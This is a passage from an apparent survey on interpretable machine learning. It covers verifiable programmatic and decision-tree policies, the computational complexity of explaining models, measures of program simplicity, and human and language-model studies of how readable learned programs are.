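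if −0.011 < TrackPos < 0.011 then PID(RPM, 0.45, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39) else PID(RPM, 0.39, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39).

The program has much the same form as the earlier one and is shorter because PID is now a primitive. An engineer will find it easier to read, but anyone else has to look up what PID does and what each number means.

Over 25 training runs on Aalborg, PROPEL's programs had a median best lap of 147 seconds and crashed in 12% of runs, compared with 163 seconds and 40% for NDPS. PROPEL's programs did less well on new tracks than the 2018 table suggests. They crashed in more than half of the runs on 10 of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, compared with 18 for the networks.

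Both papers also proved statements about their programs. One proof in the 2018 paper shows that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, two consecutive outputs of the Aalborg accelerator program differ by less than 0.49. A person can check this by hand. The derivative term can change the output by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.29, and the proportional term by about 0.02. Crossing the edge of the band shifts the target by 0.04, which changes the output by another 0.16. The integral term adds almost nothing, so the total is about 0.48.

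Another proof shows that the output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is of little use, because the simulator limits actions to a much narrower range. They did not attempt such proofs for the network. It had three layers of 600 units, and Reluplex, the verification tool they considered, had been tested only on networks up to 300 units wide.

### From linear rules to unrestricted recursion

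These proofs were possible because the sketch leaves out so much. Adding features to a language lets programs do more, or do it in less space, but makes some questions about them harder to answer. A useful test question is whether any input can make a given program output "full throttle".

The simplest language contains only linear rules, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. To answer the test question, a computer sets each input to the extreme that gives the higher total and checks whether the total reaches the threshold. But no linear rule can express "exactly one of these two warning lights is on". If the total falls short of the threshold when both lights are off and reaches it when either one is on, then each light raises the total, so the total also reaches the threshold when both are on.

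Decision trees add conditions, and three questions are enough for the warning lights. The test question is still easy to answer, since a computer only has to look for a "full throttle" leaf that some input can reach. But a tree that checks one input at a time may need a huge number of leaves to reproduce a simple linear rule, for the same reason that the tree for |x − y| needed about 40,000.

A loop-free program can store intermediate results, reuse them and combine conditions freely. If all the inputs are yes-or-no values, a tree can express every function that such a program can, but the program can be far shorter. For example, to report whether an odd number of twenty switches are on, a tree has to test every switch on every path, which takes 2²⁰ leaves, or more than a million. A loop-free program needs nineteen operations, each combining the running answer with the next switch.

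The shorter text turns the test question into the satisfiability problem, which is harder. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but no known method finds one in every case in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's length. The choice of primitives can also make the test question undecidable, even without a loop. A loop-free program that can multiply whole numbers of any size can test whether its inputs solve a given polynomial equation, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether a whole-number solution exists.

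A bounded fold repeats an operation a fixed number of times. It adds no new functions to the language, because one can always write out the repetitions. The fold in the racing program, for example, sums five numbers. But a short fold can produce many paths through a program. If its function contains one condition, five readings give up to 32 paths, and fifty give up to about 10¹⁵.

A fold over a history of any length is more powerful. Each run still ends, because each history is finite, but the question of whether some history leads to full throttle now covers infinitely many lengths. If the running result can take only finitely many values, the program is a finite automaton and the question remains decidable. If the result can include whole numbers of any size, the fold can simulate any computer, one step per reading, so no algorithm can decide the question in general. The PIRL language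 avoids this by limiting its folds to a fixed number of recent readings.

A program with unrestricted recursion, or with loops that run until some condition holds, can compute anything a computer can. Rajabpour and colleagues gave an agent the task of crossing a large grid with few walls, which requires it to remember where it has been. A system that used a language model to write Python programs produced, for example, breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all positions one step away, then two steps away, and so on. The program, developed on 20-by-20 grids, also solved 100-by-100 grids. A neural network with a built-in memory mostly failed on both sizes. The comparison is not quite even, because the search algorithm assumes the agent can jump between distant positions.

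A language that can express every computable function is subject to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, not properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always decide whether a program ever outputs "full throttle". Suppose one could. For any program P and any input, we could build a new program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then outputs "full throttle". The new program outputs "full throttle" exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether any program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

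Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. That can be extremely hard even for a loop of a few lines. One such loop goes through the numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, it adds up the divisors of n and calculates H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. It stops if the sum of the divisors is greater than H + exp(H) × ln(H). For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32, so the loop continues. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that this loop runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone with a scientific calculator could follow its steps, but nobody knew whether it would ever stop until Alpöge released his proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

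### What it costs to explain a decision

Someone refused a loan by a program wants to know why, and answering that question can also take little or much computation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how hard such questions are to answer. They defined one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it for the first class falls in an easier complexity class. They considered three questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

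A small linear rule illustrates all three. Suppose a bank gives 3 points for a steady income, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves a loan at 4 points or more. An applicant with a steady income and savings but no guarantor scores 5 and gets the loan.

- The minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that one must alter to reverse the decision. Here it is one, since without the income the score drops to 2.
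- A minimum sufficient reason is a smallest set of the applicant's inputs that settles the decision whatever the others are. Here it consists of the income and the savings, which together reach 5 points.
- Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval. With the income fixed, three of the four combinations of savings and guarantor do.

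With three inputs all of this is trivial. The complexity results describe how the work grows as models get larger.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

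The decision diagrams here generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, though no path may test the same input twice. Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP, because even checking a proposed answer can be difficult. The class #P contains counting problems and is believed to be harder still.

No class of model is the easiest to analyze on every question. Trees and linear models are equally easy for finding the minimum change, linear models are easier for finding sufficient reasons, and trees are easier for counting. Multilayer networks are never easier than either. They are as hard as linear models for exact counting, but linear models still have an advantage because a computer can approximate their counts efficiently.

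In a linear model, each input contributes separately to the score, so a computer can find the smallest set that settles the decision by sorting the inputs by importance and taking them from the top. A tree has no such ranking, so the computer may have to try a great many combinations of inputs. Counting the combinations of input values that lead to a decision is easy in a tree, because each one follows exactly one path. If there are ten yes-or-no inputs and a path tests four of them, its leaf covers 2⁶ combinations, and the computer adds up the totals for the leaves that give that decision. For a linear model, counting means finding how many subsets of the weights reach a threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

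Questions about a symbolic program can still take a lot of computation to answer. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can compute the same function as any circuit of "and", "or" and "not" operations without being much larger than the circuit. Such a circuit is a loop-free program, and counting completions is already #P-complete for it. The other two questions are also as hard for circuits as for networks. By this measure, a loop-free program that combines conditions freely is no more interpretable than a network.

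The table also compares computational complexity relative to the size of each model, and trees can be much larger than networks that compute the same function. For the twenty switches, "polynomial in the size of the tree" means polynomial in more than a million leaves. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion and common beliefs about interpretability, and do not claim to have found the right definition. They also note that the comparison concerns worst cases and depends on which questions are chosen.

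*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) later supported this last caution by examining a model's behaviour as a whole instead of a single decision. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output for every applicant, so in effect it contains every input that can ever matter. Finding the smallest one takes polynomial time for a tree. For a linear model the problem is coNP-complete, and therefore hard, because the computer has to work out, for example, whether any applicant's score can be so close to the threshold that a one-point guarantor makes the difference. Linear models are therefore easier to explain than trees when the question is about one decision, but harder when it is about all decisions.

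Other variations make trees harder to explain. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding a reason for a tree's decision can become NP-hard if the reason only has to settle the decision with high probability. This holds even if the reason doesn't have to be the smallest possible, but only one from which no input can be removed. When the reason must settle the decision with certainty, finding one of this kind for a tree takes polynomial time.

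*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, and ensembles, in which many small models vote. For decision sets, even a reason with no removable input is hard to find, including when every rule is short. The same is true of an ensemble of trees, however small each tree is, if the number of trees can grow. But all the explanations studied become tractable for circuits whose wiring is simple enough by a measure called rank-width. A sketch that limits how the parts of a program connect could have the same effect.

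### Decision trees that software can check

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees as policies because existing tools can verify them. Its method, VIPER, extracts a tree from a trained network much as NDPS extracts a program. The network plays first, and VIPER records the situations it meets and the actions it takes. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records. The tree then plays, and VIPER adds the network's choices in the situations the tree reached to the records and fits a new tree. VIPER repeats this cycle and returns the best tree.

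VIPER's addition is to give more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. For each situation s it computes

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network chooses every action, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and the network chooses the rest. The minimum is over all actions, so the formula gives the loss from the worst possible move. In the video game Pong this is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle. The weighting produces much smaller trees. For a perfect score at Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, and a similar method without the weights needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size.

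The most complete verification concerned a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player has to keep it from hitting the floor. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes that scored perfectly in 50 test games. They then wrote a logical formula stating that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within a fixed time, and gave it to the program Z3, which searches for exceptions. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

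By examining this case, the researchers found a region where the tree made a clearly bad move, and they added a node to correct it. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Z3 then proved that the player never loses with either repair. Each check took just under five seconds.

They could not prove that the player wins the full game of Pong because they lacked a model of how the game works. They measured robustness instead, which is how far the inputs can move from a given situation before the action changes. Measuring it for the 769-node tree took under three seconds in each of five situations. For a neural network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These timings are from 2018 and are weak evidence of how newer tools for networks would perform.

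The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A three-node tree, which is one question with two possible answers, achieved a perfect score. The researchers used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. But in a version of the task where the cart should stay in place, neither the extracted tree nor its network was stable, meaning that neither would bring the system back to rest after a small disturbance. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to imitate a different controller. A person can read a three-node tree in a few seconds but can't tell from the tree alone whether it is stable, because that depends on how the cart and pole respond.

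### Whether easy verification means easy reading

Bastani and colleagues aimed for verification and did not test whether people could read their trees. Verma and colleagues present readability and ease of verification as two benefits of writing policies as programs. Short programs with few paths help both people and software, which is some reason to expect the two benefits to go together. But computers can handle far more text than people can. The 769-node tree is easy to verify, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable in the sense of simulatability, because people cannot do the calculations themselves. The largest tree in the VIPER paper, which controls a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes.

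For a related reason, complexity classes are a poor guide to how hard a text is to read. They describe how work grows with size, while a reader has one text of a fixed size. A person can easily answer an NP-complete question about five binary inputs by trying all 32 combinations, but would need a computer to answer a polynomial-time question about a tree with 10,000 leaves.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can use formal statements that software can check. They asked 62 adults to judge specifications in signal temporal logic, a language for statements such as "between steps 470 and 491, the height stays below 1.69". Each specification constrained a team's moves in a simple game of capture the flag, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid,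 so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but showing the specification as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

The task was harder than predicting a program's output for a single input, because the participants had to consider every possible plan. But whether something always works is the question that matters most for safety, and verification software is designed to answer it. People who cannot answer it unaided may still learn a good deal from the software. Nobody had noticed the fault in the 31-node Pong tree from its text or its test games. Once Z3 produced a specific failure, the researchers could find the bad move and correct it, which would have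 been much harder in a network.

People can also understand programs in languages where verification is hard in general. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can answer every question about Python programs. But a programmer who reads the grid-searching program will probably recognise breadth-first search and know that it finds a shortest path, because this is a long-established result and textbooks explain the proof.

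## Measuring how simple a program is

Researchers must choose how to measure a learned program's length before they can keep it short enough to read. Most count elements of its text, others count the steps it carries out, and a few base their measure on what readers found hard.

### Size, depth, operations and description length

The size of a program is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, which for a formula means the number of nodes in its tree. Size is easy to compute, but it gives every node the same weight. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (*SRBench++*, 2024) compare f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + h(x) × g(x), which has eight. They think the longer one can be easier to reason about. A reader can work out its three functions separately, whereas in the shorter one f acts on the result of g, and g acts on the result of h.

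Depth is the number of levels in the tree. Both formulas have four levels, so depth does not distinguish them. Rewriting a formula can also change its depth without changing its meaning. For example, a sum of eight variables has four levels if the program adds them in pairs and eight if it adds them one at a time. Researchers use depth mostly for decision trees, where it limits the number of questions behind any prediction. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, mention it as a measure that needs no human readers, on the assumption that a shallower tree is easier to explain. But a shallow tree can be enormously wide, as the tree for the twenty switches is with a depth of only twenty questions.

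A third measure is the number of operations a program runs for one input. In a formula without conditions, every operation runs every time, so the count adds little information beyond the program's size. In a decision tree, the count depends on the path the input takes. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, describe a tree that needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, because the second input leads to a leaf twice as deep. A three-line loop may need millions. The count reflects the work of following one prediction, but it leaves out any part of the program the input did not reach. Some researchers weight the operations by mental effort to get a "cognitive cost". For policies, some report running time or file size in bytes.

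Description length also takes the program's errors into account. It is the number of bits needed to write down the program, plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on the data:

L = L(program) + L(data | program).

For the falling stone, suppose the language has four symbols (t, a constant, addition and multiplication), so that each node takes 2 bits, and each constant takes another 10 bits for its value. The straight line 12.6 × t then takes 3 × 2 + 10 = 16 bits. Its distances at zero, one, two and three seconds are wrong by up to 7.7 metres. Storing a correction of that size to the nearest 0.1 metre takes 8 bits, so with four corrections L = 16 + 32 = 48. The curve 4.9 × t × t takes 5 × 2 + 10 = 20 bits and needs no corrections, so L = 20. Listing the four distances without a formula takes 36 bits, so by this measure the straight line is worse than no formula.

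Real measurements are noisy, so even the right formula leaves errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the second term is roughly

L(data | program) = (n/2) × log₂(2πeσ²/δ²),

where n is the number of measurements, σ is the standard deviation of the errors and δ is the precision of the recording. Halving σ saves n bits, or one bit per measurement.

Description length is attractive because it determines how much more accurate a longer program must be to be preferred. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* mentions a method that lists every expression up to a set complexity and ranks them by description length. But this tradeoff doesn't account for whether people can read the program. With 1,000 measurements, halving the error justifies up to 1,000 extra bits, which in a language of sixteen symbols could mean 250 extra nodes. The program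 with the smallest L may therefore be far too long to read, especially when there is plenty of data. De Franca and colleagues suggest using description length to measure how efficiently a formula compresses data, and add that an expert still has to interpret the result.

### Ranking formulas by size and error

Many symbolic regression tools compare formulas on size and error without fixing how much extra error is acceptable for a smaller formula. They keep the formulas that no other formula beats, which form the Pareto front. One formula beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For the stone, four candidates compare as follows.

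| Formula | Size | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 17.15 | 1 | 1,176 |
| 12.6t | 3 | 130 |
| 14.7t − 4.9 | 5 | 96 |
| 4.9t² | 5 | 0 |

The third formula drops out because the fourth has the same size and a smaller error. The other three stay on the front, including the constant 17.15, which is useless but very short. PySR can choose for the user by picking the formula where the error falls most steeply per added node.

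The sizes of formulas on such a front depend on how they are measured. In SRBench, a standard set of tests for these tools, each tool may supply its own measure of complexity. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) therefore treats the reported values as incomparable, and counts nodes after simplifying each formula with SymPy, a program for algebra. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025), which updates SRBench and compares 25 tools, also counts nodes, but makes only trivial simplifications because SymPy can make a formula longer. The same formula could thus have different sizes in the two papers.

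Aldeia and colleagues also ran the tools on data behind well-known scientific laws. For almost every problem, no tool found a formula that beat the established equation on both size and accuracy. One data set contains the distances and orbital periods of the six planets that Johannes Kepler knew. His third law says that the period grows as the distance to the power 3/2. The formula on the front that came closest to the law in size and accuracy was

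1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is the distance and both quantities are on a standardised scale. It has ten nodes and fits the data almost perfectly. But the function tanh levels off at 1, so the period can never exceed 2.76 on this scale, or about 37 years. Uranus, which was unknown to Kepler, takes 84. An astronomer would see from the tanh that something was wrong, but nothing in the formula's size or its error would give a warning.

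Simplicity is harder to compare between models of different kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses structural measures such as tree size in place of human judgments of interpretability, which are subjective. It does not rank trees against formulas, because no objective scale of interpretability covers both.

### Asking an expert

De Franca and colleagues included a human judgment in their benchmark of twelve symbolic regression tools. One task was to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious-disease expert and a co-author of the paper, rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for each tool's best model. The final score combined her rating with the model's accuracy and a simplicity score based on its number of nodes. The tool uDSR came first with a short, plausible linear model that had one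 interaction between variables.

These ratings are weak evidence about readability because they came from one person and were about trust, which also depends on whether a forecast looks right. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), an earlier report on the same competition, explains that the screen Majumder used displayed each model's accuracy and simplicity scores along with plots of its predictions. Those scores could therefore have influenced her ratings, which were meant to supplement them. The combined scores, 5.75 for uDSR and 4.66 for the tool in fifth place, do not show how much her opinion contributed.

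De Franca and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with expert evaluation. An expert first has to decide what counts as an interpretable model, comparing every pair of models would take too long, and other researchers cannot repeat an expert's evaluation when a tool improves. *ERBench* (2026) credits SRBench++ with introducing expert evaluations of interpretability to the field's benchmarks. The 2025 update by Aldeia and colleagues compared accuracy, node counts and energy use but did not include expert ratings.

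### A score fitted to readers' answers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested what people could do with formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, a few constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. For each formula, they wrote one question about simulatability and one about decomposability, each with four possible answers.

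A simulatability question asked for a formula's output or the correct graph. One example was to evaluate (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. A decomposability question asked how the formula behaves as one variable varies over a range. For 5 × √sin(x − 3.14), with x between −1 and 1, the correct answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for about half the range.

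The researchers recruited students and staff at their own institutions, along with users of Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit. The 334 respondents each answered eight questions, giving 2,672 answers in total, and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale.

Virgolin and colleagues then described each formula by four numbers:

- ℓ is its size, counting variables, constants and operations.
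- n_o is the number of operations.
- n_nao is the number of operations that are not arithmetic, such as a sine or a square root.
- n_naoc is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another.

They pooled the answers for formulas that had the same four numbers and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups. For each group they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from zero to one. A linear model fitted to these values gave, as a percentage,

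score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc.

The second and third formulas below have the same size and the same operations, and differ only in nesting. The last is the formula a program search found for the falling bowling ball, with its powers written as repeated multiplication.

| Formula | ℓ | n_o | n_nao | n_naoc | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 × t × t | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
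| sin(x) + cos(y) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
| sin(cos(x)) + y | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |
| sin(cos(√x)) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| Bowling ball | 33 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 57.2 |

Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9, since it adds two nodes and one operation. Wrapping a sine around another function lowers it by 8.6, as much as nine or ten extra additions, even though it adds only one node. This is why a formula with four nodes scores about the same as one with 33.

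The comparison with the bowling ball also applies the score outside the range of its data. The survey contained no exponentials and limited its trees to a depth of four, so we can't infer from its results how readers cope with very long formulas. In a linear model, the fortieth addition is no harder than the second, which is doubtful for anyone working in their head.

Even within the survey the fit was moderate. When the researchers predicted each group from the other 72, the model explained about 54% of the variance, with an average error of 26%. Some of the rest may be noise from small groups, and some probably comes from features that the four numbers do not capture. For instance, sin²(x) + cos²(x) gets the same score as sin²(x) + cos²(y), although many readers know that the first always equals 1. The researchers had too few respondents to separate experienced readers from beginners, and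 they assumed that simulatability and decomposability deserve equal weight.

Virgolin and colleagues also used the score to guide a search. On 13 data sets, they compared a search that minimised error and size with one that minimised error and maximised the new score. The second usually found more accurate formulas at the same position on the front. These formulas were often longer but contained fewer sines, exponentials and logarithms, and nested them less often. Virgolin and colleagues judged them at least as readable, but did not show them to a new group of readers.

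### Counting the steps a reader takes

Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of operations predicts human performance. They paid 1,000 people on the website Prolific to work through three models by hand and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried. The models were a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. For the last two, participants filled in a worksheet one multiplication at a time. They then had to say whether the model's answer would be yes or no after a small change to one input. They could see their earlier work but had no blanks to fill in.

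| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question alone. On the changed input, results for the neural network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

People took longer on models that needed more operations, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Operation count was less closely linked to accuracy than the paper's abstract suggests. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend within logistic regressions or within networks. The counts for those two kinds of model did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle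 beyond about 100 operations, but the only models in the study with that many were networks.

### What code metrics predict

Software engineers faced the same problem earlier, because companies want to know which parts of their code will be hard to maintain. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 measures: 105 of the code, 11 of its documentation and 5 of the developer's experience. They gave 63 developers up to eight pieces of code each and asked whether they understood each piece. Developers who said yes had to answer three questions to check their understanding. Across 444 evaluations, none of the 121 measures correlated significantly with either perceived or actual understanding. Models that combined several measures did better, but not well enough to be useful.

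One of the paper's examples helps explain the result. Its four lines of code use sensible names, fetch a cookie (a small piece of data that a website stores) and attach it to a web request. It would score as easy on any measure based on length or layout. But a developer who has never used these functions cannot tell whether fetching the cookie might fail or return nothing, because the functions are defined elsewhere.

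A later study, *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020), was more encouraging. It pooled about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code from ten experiments to test Cognitive Complexity, a measure that adds a point for each loop or condition and further points if it sits inside another. A loop that contains a condition scores 3, while a choice between several cases scores 1. An older measure, which counts independent paths, gives the loop 2 and the choice 3. Higher Cognitive Complexity went with longer reading times and lower ratings of understandability. Results for the correctness of answers were mixed.

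Nesting mattered here, as it did in the survey of formulas. The formula score and Cognitive Complexity have little else in common, so this agreement is some evidence that nesting does cause difficulty.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe a study by Kasto and colleagues of answers in a first-year programming exam. Nesting depth and the number of paths through a program correlated with how well students traced its output by hand, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. A measure of how hard a program is to simulate may therefore be a poor guide to whether people understand what it is for.

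### A language model as the reader

Human tests are slow and expensive, particularly for policies, where readers must understand both programming and the task. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) replaces the human reader with GPT-4. One copy of the model is given a program and a description of its language, and explains the program in ordinary words. A second copy tries to reconstruct the program from only the explanation and the language description. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon, to prevent the first from simply restating the code. The LINT score measures how closely the reconstructed program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts.

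On ten simple tasks in the programming language C, such as listing prime numbers, GPT-4 reconstructed every clearly written program but none of the obscure versions, which had won a contest for unreadable code. Bashir and colleagues also tested 20 learned policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. The reconstructed policies chose the same action as the originals in 94.5% of situations. That figure fell to 86.6% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each policy, and to 73.2% when they added 23. At that point the explanation was hardly helping, since another policy picked at random from the same set matched the original in 73.3% of situations.

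The useless lines also made the policies longer, so a simple line count would have ranked the three versions in the same order. The C programs are a better test because the obscure ones can be very short. But in both tests the researchers assumed that obscured code is less interpretable and did not check the scores against human readers. They regard user studies as the gold standard and warn that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than the people a policy is meant to teach. The scores also depend on GPT-4, a model from 2023. A stronger model would probably decode some of the programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to understand.

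Bashir and colleagues advise against using LINT as a target for a program search. A search rewarded for successful reconstruction could favour programs whose explanations convey the code in a form that no person would find helpful.

### Why every length depends on a language

A new primitive shortens only the formulas that use it, so it can reverse a ranking by size. In a language with multiplication and max (the larger of two numbers), x² is x × x and has three nodes, while |x| is max(x, −1 × x) and has five. If the designer adds absolute value as a primitive, |x| has two nodes and becomes the simpler of the two.

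The mathematical theory of complexity offers a partial answer to this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For two general-purpose programming languages A and B,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the same for every x. The proof is short. In language A, one can write an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in B. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x, and the result is an A program that produces x. Its length is the length of the B program plus the length of the interpreter, which is c. The same argument works in the other direction with a different constant.

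The constant hardly matters for very large objects. If x needs a billion bits in one language, an interpreter of 100,000 bits changes the total by a hundredth of a percent. But readable programs are short, and if two formulas take 20 and 48 bits in one language, a constant of 100,000 bits means that either could be the shorter one in another language. Small domain-specific languages usually lack even this guarantee, because they are too limited to express interpreters for one another. No algorithm can compute K(x) in general, so researchers have to use approximations, which also depend on the choice of language.

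### How a long program becomes a single call

Some systems change their own language as they learn. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with a few primitives and a collection of tasks. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, then adds fragments that recur in the solutions to its library as new primitives. A neural network learns which primitives are likely to help with which tasks, and the cycle repeats. In one experiment, DreamCoder learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that finds the largest number, the second largest, and so on. The same program needs 32 function calls when written in the original primitives.

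A smaller example shows where the length goes. Suppose a biologist films three mice and wants a program that measures how spread out they are, by adding up the three distances between them. The language has only variables, addition, subtraction, multiplication and square roots. The distance between a mouse at (x₁, y₁) and another at (x₂, y₂) is

√((x₁ − x₂) × (x₁ − x₂) + (y₁ − y₂) × (y₁ − y₂)),

which has 16 nodes. The whole program adds three such expressions and has 50.

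A library learner would notice the repeated pattern and define it as dist. Each distance now takes five nodes, one for the call and four for the coordinates, so the program shrinks to 17. If the biologist often needs the total, the learner may define that too, as spread. The program is then

spread(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃),

a single call with seven nodes. The computer still carries out the same 26 basic operations. By the formula of Virgolin and colleagues, the score rises from 45.9 to 73.8 if one counts spread as a single non-arithmetic operation, although the calculation has not changed.

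Counting the library as well as the program gives a fairer total. The definition of dist has 16 nodes, the definition of spread has 17 and the call has 7, which makes 40. That is still less than 50, because the program uses dist three times and the library defines it only once. If the learner had turned the whole 50-node program into a primitive without defining dist first, the total would have been 57. DreamCoder counts the size of the library in the total it minimises, so defining a primitive that it uses only once does not reduce that total.

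But code with a smaller total is not always easier to read. Most people know what a distance is, so dist saves them from having to recognise the formula each time. The name helps here, and library learners do not normally supply such names. DreamCoder's new functions have numbers for names, so a person has to work out from the definition that one of them finds the largest number in a list.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) proposes searching among functions whose building blocks and complexity match the user's knowledge. One could apply the same idea to program length by including the definitions the reader has to look up. For a biologist who already uses both functions, the program has 7 nodes. It has 24 for someone who knows what a distance is but not what spread is, and 40 for someone who has to look up both.

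## Testing programs on human readers

A program can score well on every measure of simplicity without helping its readers learn anything. The survey of formulas and the worksheets tested whether people could calculate with a text in front of them. A harder test is whether reading a learned program makes people better at the task it performs.

### Explanation as a measurable effect

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, made this test part of a set of criteria for learning systems that he published in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise the three criteria:

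- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches the result to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

A network that recognises more photographs correctly as its training data grows is a weak learner in this sense. A program search is a strong learner whether it returns 4.9t² or a tree with 40,000 leaves, because the strong criterion concerns only the form of the result. The ultra-strong criterion depends on whether readers can do more after seeing the program than after studying the data alone. This comparison matters because someone who looks at the stone's distances for long enough may find the pattern unaided, in which case the formula would have taught them nothing.

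Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the criterion as a difference between two averages. One group of people studies a set of examples. Another group studies the same examples together with an explanation based on the program that a computer learned from them. Both groups then answer new questions of the same kind. The explanatory effect is

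E = C_ex − C,

where C_ex is the mean accuracy of the group that received the explanation and C is the mean accuracy of the group that did not. If the groups score 70% and 55%, the effect is 15 percentage points. It can also be negative, which means that the explanation did harm.

Under this definition, a program's effect depends on the task and the readers, so the same program could help programmers but confuse schoolchildren. The definition also measures learning, which requires more than following instructions, because readers have to apply what they learned from the program to cases they have not seen.

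### The first demonstration

Muggleton and colleagues tested people on rules from inductive logic programming, a kind of program learning that writes its results as logical rules. The rules were in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A typical one is

p(X, Y) :- q1(X, Z), q2(Z, Y).

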